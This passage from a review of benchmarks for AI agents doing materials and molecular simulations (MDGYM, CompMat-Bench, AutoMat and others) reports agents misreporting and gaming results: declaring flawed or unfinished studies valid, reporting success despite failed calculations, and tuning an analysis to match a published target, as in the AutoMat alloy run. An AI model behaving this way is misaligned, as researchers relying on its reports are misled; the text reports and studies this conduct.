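The two strongest models did not take part, so the 28% can't be read as their error rate. The chosen problems also seem easier than average, since DeepSeek scored 44% on them, compared with 15.5 to 24.5% on the full benchmark. Analysis might fail more often on harder problems. The experiment still shows that a perfect simulation would not have been enough for the two models tested.

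### Knowledge questions and simulations

The same models did very well when they only had to answer questions. On MD-QA, a separate set of questions about molecular dynamics, the four models scored between 89% and 97.5%. On 160 questions that Kumar and colleagues wrote about MDGYM's own problems, Opus and GPT 5.5 scored 90%, DeepSeek 88% and Qwen 80%. For example, one question is about how to define the box height in a two-dimensional LAMMPS simulation, and the correct option is a negligible thickness, such as −0.5 to 0.5.

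Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models know the individual commands and concepts but fail to combine them into a consistent input. The high share of specification errors supports this. The gap between the models' scores on the questions and on the simulations is weaker evidence. Picking the right option from a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, and a simulation requires many correct decisions. An agent that gets each of ten independent decisions right 90% of the time will finish without a mistake only 35% of the time.

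### What the slips look like

Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, look more closely at the mistakes in LAMMPS inputs. They had eight models write complete scripts in one attempt, without running them or seeing error messages. Each model wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks, 240 in total. The tasks were to equilibrate aluminium at 300 K, melt nickel by heating it from 300 to 2500 K, and fire a block of niobium into a larger one at 2 km/s.

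A parser checked the syntax of each script, and LAMMPS then ran it for ten steps. If the run failed, Holbrook and colleagues replaced the force field with a dummy that exerts no force, to see whether the force field was the only obstacle. Finally, they compared the script's settings with a checklist for the task.

| Task | Passed the parser | Ran, with the dummy if needed | Fully correct as written |
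| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aluminium | 76 of 80 | 67 of 80 | 58 of 80 |
| Nickel | 69 of 80 | 57 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Niobium | 48 of 80 | 13 of 80 | 1 of 80 |

GPT-5 wrote the only correct niobium script. Domain experts checked the scripts of the five older models by hand. For the three models from 2026, the figures in the last column come from an automatic check, so they are provisional. The parser accepted 91% of the 2026 models' scripts, against 74% for the older models, but none of the 2026 models wrote a correct niobium script.

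Most of the slips are small:

- Several models used the force-field command `eam` where the potential file needed `eam/alloy`. The two commands implement closely related models of metals but differ in how they are used. Faults in this command affected nearly a third of the 150 scripts by the older models.
- Some scripts gave the crystal a lattice constant of 1 ångström, a generic placeholder. For aluminium the value is about 4.05.
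- Many niobium scripts set the projectile's speed to 2000. In the units of those scripts, ångströms per picosecond, 2 kilometres per second is 20, so the projectile would fly a hundred times too fast.
- GPT-5.4 routinely placed the `run_style` command before the command that creates the simulation box, which stops LAMMPS whatever the numbers are.
- Some scripts used a form of the `velocity` command that doesn't exist, to add the impact speed to the atoms' thermal motion.

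A setting that looks wrong can also be correct. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 started the aluminium atoms at 600 K for an equilibration at 300 K. The expert judged the script fully correct, but a checker that only compared the two temperatures would have rejected it. Atoms that start on perfect lattice sites soon convert about half of their kinetic energy into potential energy, so a crystal that starts at 600 K settles near 300 K even without a thermostat. The nickel task prescribes starting velocities at 600 K for a run that begins at 300 K.

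That later experiment ran Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, with the parser and the ten-step run available as a tool. Each model did each task once, and five of the six scripts were correct. In Sonnet's niobium script, an extra factor of the lattice constant made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction. The script passed every automatic check, and only the human reviewer caught the mistake.

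Holbrook and colleagues say the tool helped, but six runs can't show how much. Both models' scripts passed the automatic stages almost at once, so the models made few repairs. Opus 4.7 had already passed the first two tasks ten times out of ten without the tool. It improved only on the niobium task, where it wrote a correct script in its one attempt with the tool and in none of ten without it. The harness alone may have produced that improvement.

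### Longer studies without a recipe

MDGYM's task descriptions usually state the method. Kumar and colleagues name open-ended problems as the next step, where the agent would choose the method and judge whether the run was long enough. MDArena, a benchmark from August 2026, takes its tasks from real biomolecular research projects but tests only system preparation, analysis and post-processing, not the run itself. *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on MDArena often carried out the individual operations but failed the whole task because they left out essential steps or didn't verify enough.

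ElectrolyteMD-Bench, published in September 2026, includes running the simulations as part of the task. The agent compares three battery electrolytes that contain the same lithium salt at different concentrations. It receives the force field and the compositions and decides everything else, including when to stop. Each system has about 50,000 atoms and can be run for up to 100 nanoseconds of simulated time. An LLM judge and then human experts graded 21 items, from the energy minimization to whether the final claim was honest.

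Eight combinations of model and harness each completed one study. All 24 simulations were valid, but none of the eight studies met all the requirements. These agents ran simulations more successfully than MDGYM's, but they used GROMACS, where MDGYM's stronger models also finished most runs, and they had newer models and far more time.

The agents made errors in their analysis and reporting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the OpenCode harness combined a formula for the transference number, the share of the current that lithium carries, with coefficients that followed a different sign convention, so all three of its values were invalid. It blamed two of them on insufficient sampling, though a longer run would not have fixed them, and described the third as converged. MiniMax-M3 listed four kinds of required analysis as unfinished, then called its study clean and valid.

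GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex came closest, and its main technical weakness was too little data for the transport properties. In three runs by Wu, Niu and colleagues, the agent kept 5, 2 and 20 nanoseconds of production data, although it was allowed up to 100 nanoseconds per system. In the most concentrated electrolyte, the lithium diffusion coefficient from the second run was 11.6 times that from the first. The agent noted that the sampling was insufficient, but in all three runs it declared that it had recovered a valid study.

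## Single research steps and whole workflows: CompMat-Bench

Zhang and colleagues ran the demanding simulations in CompMat-Bench once beforehand, whereas MDGYM and ElectrolyteMD-Bench have every agent run its own simulations. The benchmark came out in October 2026, and a later version added models released in November. It has 94 tasks from 15 published studies in computational materials science and involves 12 simulation codes, most often VASP (28 tasks), Quantum ESPRESSO (11) and LAMMPS (10). The pass rates below are full-success rates.

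### From a paper to a set of tasks

Zhang and colleagues started with 1,912 articles that appeared in four journals between January and March 2026. They kept computational studies that examined real materials and had a checkable result. To lower the chance that models had seen the answers in training, they excluded studies made public before August 2025. They picked 14 of the remaining 72 by hand and added a pilot study from September 2025.

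A language model then split each paper into research steps, and the researchers checked the result. A step is one calculation that produces a new physical quantity shown in a main figure or table. Each paper's 6 to 18 steps form a graph, with an arrow from each step to any step that uses its result. Zhang and colleagues chose 3 to 7 steps from each graph, including everything the chosen steps depend on. Of the 65 steps they chose, 30 needed a computing cluster and 35 ran within minutes on one machine.

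A step that needs a cluster normally becomes two tasks, one to prepare the input files and one to analyse the stored output. If a step needs little compute, the agent does the whole calculation. The benchmark has 30 input tasks, 29 analysis tasks and 35 run-and-analyse tasks. The reference values come from the researchers' own calculations. These sometimes differ from the published values, mostly because papers leave out some of the inputs.

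### A worked example: magnetic waves in chromium nitride

Eight of the tasks come from *Semiclassical model of magnons in double-layered antiferromagnets* (Kim, Jirák and colleagues, 2024), a study of chromium nitride (CrN). Each chromium atom acts as a small magnet with a spin S of 3/2. Below 287 K the magnets order in layers, two pointing one way and the next two the other way. A magnon is a wave of small tilts in this order. Its energy depends on the exchange constants, J, which measure how strongly neighbouring magnets are coupled. Each chromium atom has twelve near neighbours at four slightly different distances, so there are four constants to find.

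Kim and colleagues calculated the four exchange constants with a chain of programs. VASP computes the structure and the electronic states. Wannier90 converts those states into Wannier functions, which are centred on the atoms, and TB2J computes the exchange constants from these functions. The results, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), were −0.26 for J₁, −4.96 for J₂, −3.54 for J₃ and −1.01 for J₄. A last program calculates the magnon energies from the four constants.

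CompMat-Bench has one task for each of three stages: preparing the inputs for VASP, Wannier90 and TB2J, extracting the constants from finished output, and calculating the magnon energies from given constants. A mistake in one task can't affect the next, because each starts from the researchers' own files.

One of the graded numbers in the last task is the gap between the two magnon branches at the zone boundary, where the wave is twice as long as the repeating unit of the layers. At that wavelength the branches lie 8S|J₁| above and below a common energy, so

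gap = 16 S |J₁| = 24 |J₁|

The reference value is 6.1272 meV, with a tolerance of 10%. The gap depends on J₁, the smallest of the four constants and the hardest to compute accurately. In a fit by Kim and colleagues, J₁ is the sum of two opposing effects, −9.21 and +8.96 meV, which nearly cancel. A 1% error in the first changes J₁ by more than a third.

Conventions can also cause silent errors. According to TB2J's *Frequently asked questions*, constants from different sources may differ because of a factor of one half or because one source sets the spin length to 1. For chromium nitride, setting the spin length to 1 changes the constants by a factor of S², or 2.25.

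### Grading an input file without running it

VASP reads its settings from a text file named INCAR. Where MatToolBench matches some files line by line, Zhang and colleagues compare the effective value of each required setting, so an agent can leave a setting out if the program's default is right. Their 1,191 checks fall into these groups:

| Kind of check | What passes | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
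| Range | A number within a tolerance, or on the right side of a bound | 696 |
| Physical equivalence | Any of several equivalent settings, a shifted or symmetric copy of the crystal, or values that agree across files | 192 |
| Decisive settings | A file with a required setting, or without a forbidden one, whatever else it contains | 184 |
| Exact match | The one right count, label, sign or index in an analysis task | 105 |
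| Other | A fixed order, protocol or syntax | 14 |

About 90% of the checks can accept an answer that differs from the reference. The comparisons across files can catch some specification errors before any program runs. But the median task has 12 checks and the largest has 55, and one failed check fails the task. While reading failed runs, Zhang and colleagues found and fixed several rules that had rejected correct answers, and they say that others may remain.

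*INCARBench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used stricter rules for some settings. In June 2026 the team had 19 model configurations write INCAR files for 48 materials and four types of calculation, then compared the files with Materials Project records. Settings that define the physics, such as the starting magnetic moments, had to match exactly. Numerical settings, such as the energy cutoff, could differ within a tolerance. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 84.7%.

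Scores were much lower when a file counted only if all its critical settings were right. The models had most trouble with magnetic materials and with oxides that need DFT+U, which adds an energy term for strongly localized electrons. Shao and colleagues point out that several files can be reasonable for the same calculation, so requiring an exact match with one record will reject some valid choices.

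Shao and colleagues also tested repair by giving the models 576 files, a third of them correct and the rest with planted errors. Most models were better at leaving correct settings alone than at fixing wrong ones, so the results only weakly support their claim that preserving valid settings is a major bottleneck.

### Two lengths and two levels of guidance

To test longer chains, Zhang and colleagues linked the steps of eight studies into workflows, seven with three stages and one with four. The agent starts from the initial inputs and runs every calculation itself. It has 128 processor cores and up to five hours for a workflow, compared with four cores and one hour for a single task. In both cases it has no internet access but can read offline manuals for the codes.

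Each workflow comes with two prompts. The full-guidance prompt explains the method, and the reduced prompt omits any method detail that the grader doesn't check. For the magnon calculation, the reduced prompt leaves out the two mathematical steps that turn coupled spins into wave energies. Of the single tasks, 52 also have a reduced prompt, and the other 42 had no such detail to remove. The two task lengths and two levels of guidance give four conditions.

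Workflows are longer than single tasks, but the agent also has more time, can run codes such as VASP that it can't run in a single task, and is graded only on the final result. An agent can therefore do better on a workflow than on its parts.

### Results

The table gives pass rates in percent for nine models in MatClaw, a harness in which the agent works by writing and running Python code. Zhang and colleagues ran each single task once and each workflow three times at each level of guidance. The columns comparing reduced with full guidance cover only the 52 tasks that have two prompts.

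| Model | All 94 tasks, full guidance | 52 tasks, full | 52 tasks, reduced | Workflows, full | Workflows, reduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9 | 96 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.8 | 96 | 94 | 100 | 88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.7 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | 88 | 88 | 92 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.4 | 90 | 83 | 79 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 68.1 | 62 | 60 | 54 | 33 |
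| GLM-5.3 | 66.0 | 65 | 60 | 67 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.0 | 63 | 54 | 42 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 62.8 | 60 | – | – | – |

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest score in the first column mostly because it was slow. It failed to finish 34 tasks within the hour. When Zhang and colleagues gave it two and a half hours for those tasks, its pass rate rose from 62.8% to 91.5%.

Input preparation was the hardest kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 77% of these tasks and 97% of the others. The harness made almost no difference to this model, which passed 85 tasks in MatClaw and 86 in Codex CLI. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed one task fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its run cost $106 rather than $27 because it took a median of 56 steps per task, compared with 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

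For the three strongest models with results in all four conditions, neither a longer task nor reduced guidance alone lowered pass rates much. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 88% of the 52 single tasks at both levels of guidance and 92% of the fully guided workflow runs. It passed 75% of the workflow runs with reduced guidance, in which the agent has to plan the whole calculation as well as carry it out. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon passed every fully guided workflow run and 88% of those with reduced guidance.

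Zhang and colleagues conclude that each factor alone lowers the weaker agents' pass rates. That fits DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but two other weak agents, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, stayed within eight points of their single-task scores when only one factor changed. Qwen3.8-Max lost another 21 points when a workflow also had reduced guidance, and all five extra failures were runs that hit the time limit. The differences amount to only a few runs, since 88% means that 21 of 24 passed, and the confidence intervals on such small samples are wide.

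### Repeated runs and the cost of long tasks

Because one run per task might mislead, three of the models also attempted 20 of the single tasks five more times. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 62 of its 100 runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash 88 and GPT-5.6 Sol 93, the same order as in the single runs. DeepSeek had mixed results on 11 of the 20 tasks, passing some attempts and failing others. GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed results on only two, and five of its seven failures came from one task that it never passed. For the stronger models, then, a failure usually comes from a difficulty in the task that repeated attempts won't overcome.

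Single-task scores also predicted the order of the models on workflows. Over the seven models with results in all four conditions, the rank correlation was 0.93 with full guidance and 0.92 with reduced guidance. The 94 single tasks take a typical model about 75 core-hours, roughly 2% of the 3,300 or so that the 24 workflow runs take. However, single-task scores predict the models' workflow scores much less well than their order. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were one task apart on the full set of single tasks but 21 points apart on workflows with reduced guidance.

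### Mostly scientific errors in workflows

Zhang and colleagues classified the failed runs of the same three models, partly with generative AI tools whose work they reviewed. Scientific errors were choosing the wrong physics, such as leaving out a correction for a polar surface, or implementing the right physics incorrectly, such as with a sign error. Operational errors were misusing the software or breaking the task's format rules. The 90 failures in single tasks included 42 scientific and 44 operational errors.

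Of the 50 workflow failures, 38 were scientific, and 11 of the other 12 were DeepSeek runs that reached the time limit. Among the scientific failures, wrong implementation caused 7 with full guidance and 15 with reduced guidance, while wrong physics caused 8 with each. Most of the extra failures therefore came from agents that chose a suitable method but carried it out incorrectly.

All 18 cases of software misuse by these models came from input tasks, where the agent wrote files without running the program. In a workflow, the program stops with a message, so the agent can correct the file. However, two other models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, made three such errors between them in workflows.

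### A warning in the agent's own output

Fifteen runs of the chromium nitride workflow failed, and in nine of them the agent's output showed a problem. Wannier90 prints the spread of each Wannier function, which measures how far the function extends from its centre. In the runs that passed, the spreads were between 25 and 28 square ångströms. In those nine failing runs, either the spreads reached 105 to 215 square ångströms or the step that separates the relevant electronic states from the others did not converge. The agents still computed exchange constants from these functions, with errors of up to 116%.

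The figures only make sense as totals. With the orbitals that Kim and colleagues used, the four chromium and four nitrogen atoms in the unit cell give 32 functions, so a passing run averages 0.8 to 0.9 square ångströms per function and a failing run averages more than 3.

Zhang and colleagues speculate that the agents lacked this diagnostic knowledge because researchers learn it through practice and seldom write it down. But the developers of TB2J advise users in their tutorial to check the spreads in the Wannier90 output, and give typical values below 1 for 3d orbitals and below 2 for oxygen 2p orbitals. In the program's FAQ, they also recommend comparing the electronic bands from the Wannier functions with those from DFT. A lack of documentation is therefore a weak explanation for this failure. The agents may not have thought to look for a check, since no program had reported an error.

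### The same mistake from different models

Zhang and colleagues also found six input tasks on which different models made the same mistake. The table covers the four agents in their first comparison. These agents used only three models, because both MatClaw and Codex CLI ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Input | Shared mistake | Models that made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAMMPS, twisted bilayer of WS₂ and WSe₂ | Two element names in a line that needs six | All three |
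| VASP, bilayer of WS₂ and WSe₂ | No correction for the van der Waals attraction between the layers | All three |
| VASP, Wannier90 and TB2J, chromium nitride | File names ending in "up" and "dn", where VASP writes "1" and "2" | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| VAMPIRE (a magnetic simulation code), chromium nitride | No labels to tell the groups of chromium atoms apart, so the program builds only one group | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol |
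| VASP, chromium nitride and V₂CoAl (two tasks) | No correction for the non-spherical charge around the metal atoms | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash |

The LAMMPS mistake is the most consistent, occurring in all 15 trials of the repeated runs. The LAMMPS manual page *pair_style kolmogorov/crespi/z command* shows why. Its example describes two layers of graphene, which have two atom types, and ends with two element names. A reader can't tell whether the names belong to the two types in that command or to every type in the system. LAMMPS needs a name for every type in the system, so the task's bilayer, with six atom types, needs six names.

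Zhang and colleagues say that no error message revealed the mistake, because the task required only the input files. But their agents could run LAMMPS during single tasks. Unless the prompt ruled it out, a trial run of a few steps, like those in the tests by Holbrook and colleagues, might have exposed the mistake.

A trial run wouldn't catch most of the other mistakes. A wrong file name should stop TB2J, but VASP will relax a bilayer without van der Waals forces and print a plausible structure. The missing charge correction and the missing labels in VAMPIRE are also likely to cause silent errors.

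### Little room at the top

GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92 of the 94 single tasks, so these tasks can hardly separate it from a stronger model. The three best models together failed nine times in the first column of the table above, six of them for breaking format or task rules. The workflow and reduced-guidance tests still separate the models, but they have few runs, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test GPT-6.2 Astra on either. They plan to add tasks to both. They also left out studies whose main contribution is a new idea or concept, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent can do that kind of research.

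The date rule gives less protection than it seems to. Kim and colleagues posted their preprint in December 2024, eight months before the cutoff, so the rule should have excluded their study, which is the source of eight tasks and one workflow. The published value of J₁ is −0.2553 meV, and 24 times 0.2553 is 6.1272, exactly the reference value. Either the benchmark researchers' own calculation matched the published constant to four digits or the task uses that constant, although they write that they copied no values from the source papers. This matters little in the single task, where the agent receives the constants anyway. In the workflow, a model that had memorized the paper would have an advantage, yet 15 runs still failed.

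To check for memorization, Zhang and colleagues split the 94 tasks into an earlier and a later half by the publication date of their source studies. For six of seven models, the number of tasks passed differed by at most two between the halves. But all the studies appeared within about seven months, and the newest models came out at least half a year after the last study, so those models could have been trained on papers from both halves.

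## Reproducing claims from published papers: AutoMat

In AutoMat, the agent starts with a published result and has to work out how to reproduce it, whereas in CompMat-Bench it has to find a result it doesn't know. Huang, Cao and colleagues introduced AutoMat in May 2026 in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* It contains 85 claims from ten papers, covering DFT, molecular dynamics, machine-learning models of materials and the motion of dislocations, the line defects that let metals deform. Materials scientists wrote 96 candidate claims with help from the papers' original authors, and a second review removed 11.

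The agent receives the claim, the paper and any supplied files. It has up to 96 processor cores and 72 hours, with Quantum ESPRESSO and LAMMPS already installed, and at the end it reports whether its evidence supports the claim. CompMat-Bench avoids most of this computation by storing the simulation outputs in advance.

Huang and colleagues sort the claims by how much the agent has to rebuild:

- **From the paper alone (33 claims).** The agent reconstructs the calculation from the text and runs it with standard software. Some of these claims come with a template or an example input.
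- **From supplied code (41 claims).** The agent also gets custom code, trained models or data that the calculation needs.
- **Interpretation (11 claims).** The agent gets finished simulation outputs and has to analyse them.

Reconstructing a DFT calculation from a paper's text is hard because researchers seldom publish their input files or list every setting. They expect readers to know the usual choices.

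### A judge that opens the files

Each claim already includes the answer, so a grader can't just compare the agent's final number with the published one. Instead, an LLM judge searches the run's folder, reads the logs, code and outputs, and compares them with a step-by-step procedure that the agent never sees. It scores the method, execution, accuracy, completeness and scientific rigour, then gives the whole run a score from 1 to 5.

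A score of 5 means the agent used the exact method and got a result within the reported tolerance. A 4 allows one or two minor faults and a result within about twice the tolerance. A 3 means the method is roughly right, but some parameters differ or the result is too far off. Only runs that score 4 or 5 count as successes.

To calibrate the judge, Huang and colleagues had materials scientists score 40 of the runs. Each scientist scored runs based on a study they had written, without seeing the agent's final answer or the judge's score. The judge gave the same score in 31 runs and was within one point in 32 (80%). The weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes larger gaps more, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement.

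The success rate depends only on whether a run scores at least 4, and agreement on that was much better, with the judge and the scientists matching on 38 of the 40 runs. The judge failed 2 of the 15 runs that the scientists passed, and it passed none that they failed. Most of the larger gaps in score came from five runs that the scientists rated 3 and the judge rated 1. If this small sample is typical, the published success rates are slightly too low.

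### Results for the models of spring 2026

In the revised version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest success rate, 53%, and GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI had the lowest, 23.5%. Success rates ranged from 37 to 71% on claims with supplied code and from 36 to 45% on interpretation. When agents had only the paper to work from, all except the one with Opus had success rates close to zero.

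Huang and colleagues' project page gives a breakdown by agent, but its figures come from the first version. All rates are percentages.

| Agent | Mean score | All claims | Paper alone | Supplied code | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 3.52 | 54.2 | 8.3 | 76.9 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 3.12 | 38.8 | 3.8 | 67.7 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, purpose-built agent | 2.92 | 36.9 | 10.0 | 66.7 | 37.5 |
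| Kimi K2.5, Claude Code | 2.75 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 2.44 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 39.4 | 40.0 |

These rates can't cover all 85 claims, since no whole number out of 11 interpretation claims gives 50% or 40%. The four rates for Opus are consistent only if it had 1 success in 12 runs from the paper alone, 20 in 26 with supplied code and 5 in 10 on interpretation. That makes 26 successes in 48 runs, so the first version apparently left out many runs.

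The revised rates do fit the full set, and they change the conclusion about Opus. Its overall rate of 53% is 45 of the 85 claims. At most 29 of these can be claims with supplied code (71% of 41) and at most 5 can be interpretation claims (45% of 11). Opus must therefore have reproduced at least 11, or about a third, of the 33 claims to be reproduced from the paper alone. All the agents got either 4 or 5 interpretation claims right, so the benchmark can't rank them on these.

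Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents fail because they misunderstand the paper, by letting Opus 4.6 read the paper and the supplied files but not run anything. The judge gave it 4.88 out of 5 for understanding the claim and 3.83 for identifying the right parameters. On 28 claims it understood the claim well but scored low on the method and parameters. It often missed details such as how the data were preprocessed or which of several files was definitive.

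Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty is in recovering and running the calculation. That seems right, but the comprehension score is weak evidence for it because the agent gets the claim in plain words. They also didn't calibrate the judge for this test.

### A purpose-built agent against a general one

Huang and colleagues built an agent specifically for reproducing claims and compared it with Claude Code, a general coding tool, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both. Their agent works in four phases. It first reads the material and writes a plan, then prepares the files and software. Next, an ordinary Python program runs the planned steps in order. If a step fails, a fresh model session decides whether to retry it, change the command, skip it or stop. Finally, another session extracts the results and compares them with the claim.

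The purpose-built agent scored higher than Claude Code on 23.3% of the claims compared and lower on 31.7%, and the two tied on the rest. These percentages are consistent with a total of 60 claims, so this comparison also seems to leave out some of the 85.

Huang and colleagues report one advantage for their agent, an average scientific rigour score of 3.4 against 3.3. The p-value was 0.038 one-sided and 0.076 two-sided. They tested five scores, and five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. The evidence for better rigour is therefore weak.

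The judge found execution failures in 40% of the purpose-built agent's runs and 29% of Claude Code's. Huang and colleagues suggest that Claude Code can improvise a repair at any point, while the purpose-built agent's fixed phases make this harder. However, the purpose-built agent was overconfident in only 11% of runs, compared with 20% for Claude Code.

### What went wrong

The judge also labelled the faults in each run, and a run could have several labels. The table gives the percentage of all 85 runs with each label.

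| Label | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, purpose-built | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete procedure: the agent skips or abandons a necessary step | 47 | 52 | 59 | 41 | 66 |
| Deviation from the method: wrong data split, units, features or approximation | 19 | 31 | 29 | 32 | 20 |
| Execution failure: trouble with software, memory or time limits | 14 | 29 | 40 | 26 | 16 |
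| Overconfidence: the agent reports success despite large errors or failed calculations | 9 | 20 | 11 | 21 | 7 |
| Circular reasoning: the agent writes in the paper's value or tunes the calculation to reach it | 7 | 9 | 5 | 22 | 6 |
| Simplification: far less training or a much smaller model than the paper used | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The labels are less reliable than the scores. Materials scientists also labelled 73 runs, and their labels matched the judge's exactly in 48% of them. In 69%, the two shared at least one label or both gave none. Agreement was weakest for Kimi K2.5, at 36% and 57%, and GPT-5.4, at 40% and 53%, so their figures are the least certain. Incomplete procedures probably are frequent, since this label is the most common for all five agents, and by a wide margin for all but Kimi K2.5.

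In one run with an incomplete procedure, the claim was about how an extra bromine atom moves through caesium lead bromide, a crystal studied for solar cells. The agent had to find the atom's path and describe how the neighbouring atoms are arranged at five points along it. The supplied input described a crystal with a bromine atom missing, so it had 159 atoms instead of the 161 needed. The agent noticed this and began writing a script to add the extra atom. It then decided that the inputs were missing and that making them would take too much computing time. It stopped after 8 minutes and 40 seconds of its 72 hours, and the run scored 1.

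Another run failed because of a file name. The claim gave the energies needed to swap lead and bromine atoms in the same crystal. For each element, DFT programs need a pseudopotential, a file that stands in for the atom's inner electrons. The correct version was 1.4 for bromine and 1 for caesium and lead. The agent assumed that all three files had the same version number, searched for files that don't exist and declared the task impossible.

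Huang and colleagues present this as a deviation from the method, but the labels for an incomplete procedure or an execution failure would also fit. They acknowledge that a run that stops at a missing file could reasonably get any of the three labels.

### Knowing the answer in advance

Circular reasoning is a particular risk in AutoMat because the claim includes the value the agent is supposed to reach. In MDGYM, the reference value is hidden, so an agent can make up an answer but can't aim for the correct one. AutoMat's prompt also includes the instruction to "reproduce the given claim", which may encourage the agent to look for confirmation. The scientists identified every claim in the benchmark as reproducible, so an agent that always reports success would never endorse a false claim. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoMat can't test whether agents would recognize one.

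The run with the accuracy of 0.8894, which Hu and Wang also describe, shows how hard it is to grade such behaviour. The paper reports that a neural network predicts the phases of metal alloys with an accuracy of about 0.89 on test samples between 1250 and 1450 (in the paper's temperature units). A prediction counts as correct only if all eight of its outputs are within 0.07 of the true values. The agent loaded the right network and applied this rule correctly. But it also had to find the temperature among 35 input columns, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The right column was the last one, with

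T = 1041x + 850

where x is the rescaled value. The samples to test were therefore those with x between 0.384 and 0.576.

The agent chose column 18, tried several ranges, including 0.35 to 0.60 and 0.38 to 0.58, and kept the combination that came closest to the published accuracy. The second range is almost exactly right for the last column but meaningless in column 18. The 8,411 samples the agent selected were therefore not the ones in the claim, so the accuracy match does not show that the network works at those temperatures.

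The judge identified that the agent had tuned its calculation to match the target, which the benchmark defines as circular reasoning. It gave the run 2 for scientific rigour and 3 for method, but 5 for accuracy and 4 overall, so the run counts as a success. A judge that reads the files can therefore find this error and still pass the run if a matching result can offset it in the overall score.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule. It tests agents on reproducing results from 100 machine-learning papers, and it also tells the agent the target value. An LLM judge traces each reported number to the run that produced it and can recompute it from the saved outputs. If the agent copied the number from the paper or wrote it into the code, the score is automatically zero. That rule would not clearly cover the alloy run, where the agent did compute the number, though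 the judge also checks whether the agent used the right data.

### Many claims from one paper

Zhang and colleagues object that at least 31 of AutoMat's 85 claims come from a single paper. They counted the claims in the released dataset, so the true number could be higher. According to the dataset page, JHU CLSP's *AutoMat*, the Johns Hopkins University centre behind the data has held back a few claims whose papers are awaiting publication.

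The objection matters because claims from one paper often share software, data and unwritten conventions. An agent may pass many of them at once if it gets the shared code working, or fail them all if it can't. An agent that reproduces 40% of the other 54 claims would have an overall rate of 33% if it reproduced 20% of the 31, and 55% if it reproduced 80% of them. That 22-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst agents in the benchmark.

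The uncertainty also grows. If all 85 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval around Opus's 53% would run from about 42% to 64%. If instead results from the same paper have a correlation of 0.2 and the other nine papers supply six claims each, the 85 claims carry about as much information as 22 independent ones, and the interval runs from about 32% to 74%.

The ranking of the agents is less affected, because they all attempted the same claims, but the comparison between claim types could be distorted. If most of the 31 claims are of one type, the gap between types partly reflects how hard that one paper is. Averaging the success rate within each paper and then across the ten papers would keep any single paper from dominating the result.

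### What newer models might change

The published AutoMat results only cover models up to spring 2026. Newer models would probably do better, since the best of them passed most of CompMat-Bench's workflow runs even with reduced guidance. However, CompMat-Bench's prompts define the calculation, while an AutoMat agent has to work out much of it from the paper.

Reproducing results from supplied code has already become easy in some fields. CORE-Bench has agents rerun the code of papers in computer science, social science and medicine. On Princeton's leaderboard for the hardest level, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the maintainers report that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in their own harness, especially after they corrected some grading errors by hand, and they then declared the benchmark solved. The later Opus 4.6, also in Claude Code, still failed on at least 29% of AutoMat's claims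 with supplied code. CORE-Bench's limit of 45 minutes of computing per paper and the specialised software in materials science may each explain part of the difference.

RECLAIM, from September 2026, is the closest later test. The best agents reproduced 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models, 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where it had to write the code. These figures are a poor guide to how well the strongest models would do, since none of the four models Salunkhe and colleagues tested came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The failed runs used 29% of their computing budget on average, so most of the agents, like the one with the bromine atom, gave up early. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent implemented the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

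## Setting up fluid and finite element simulations: FoamBench and FEABench

AutoMat's agents start from a full research paper, but benchmarks for fluid dynamics and finite element analysis usually provide only a short description of a flow or an object, and the agent must write the complete solver input from it. Two such benchmarks appeared in 2025. FoamBench tests agents on OpenFOAM and compares the flow they compute with a reference solution across the whole mesh. FEABench tests them on COMSOL and checks a single number.

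### FoamBench: variations on eleven tutorials

*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue et al., 2025) contains three tests of how well language models handle computational fluid dynamics. One has 90 multiple-choice questions, and another has 24 problems in which the model writes its own solver in Python. In the third, FoamBench, the model has to produce a working OpenFOAM case, typically six or seven files totaling 300 to 600 lines.

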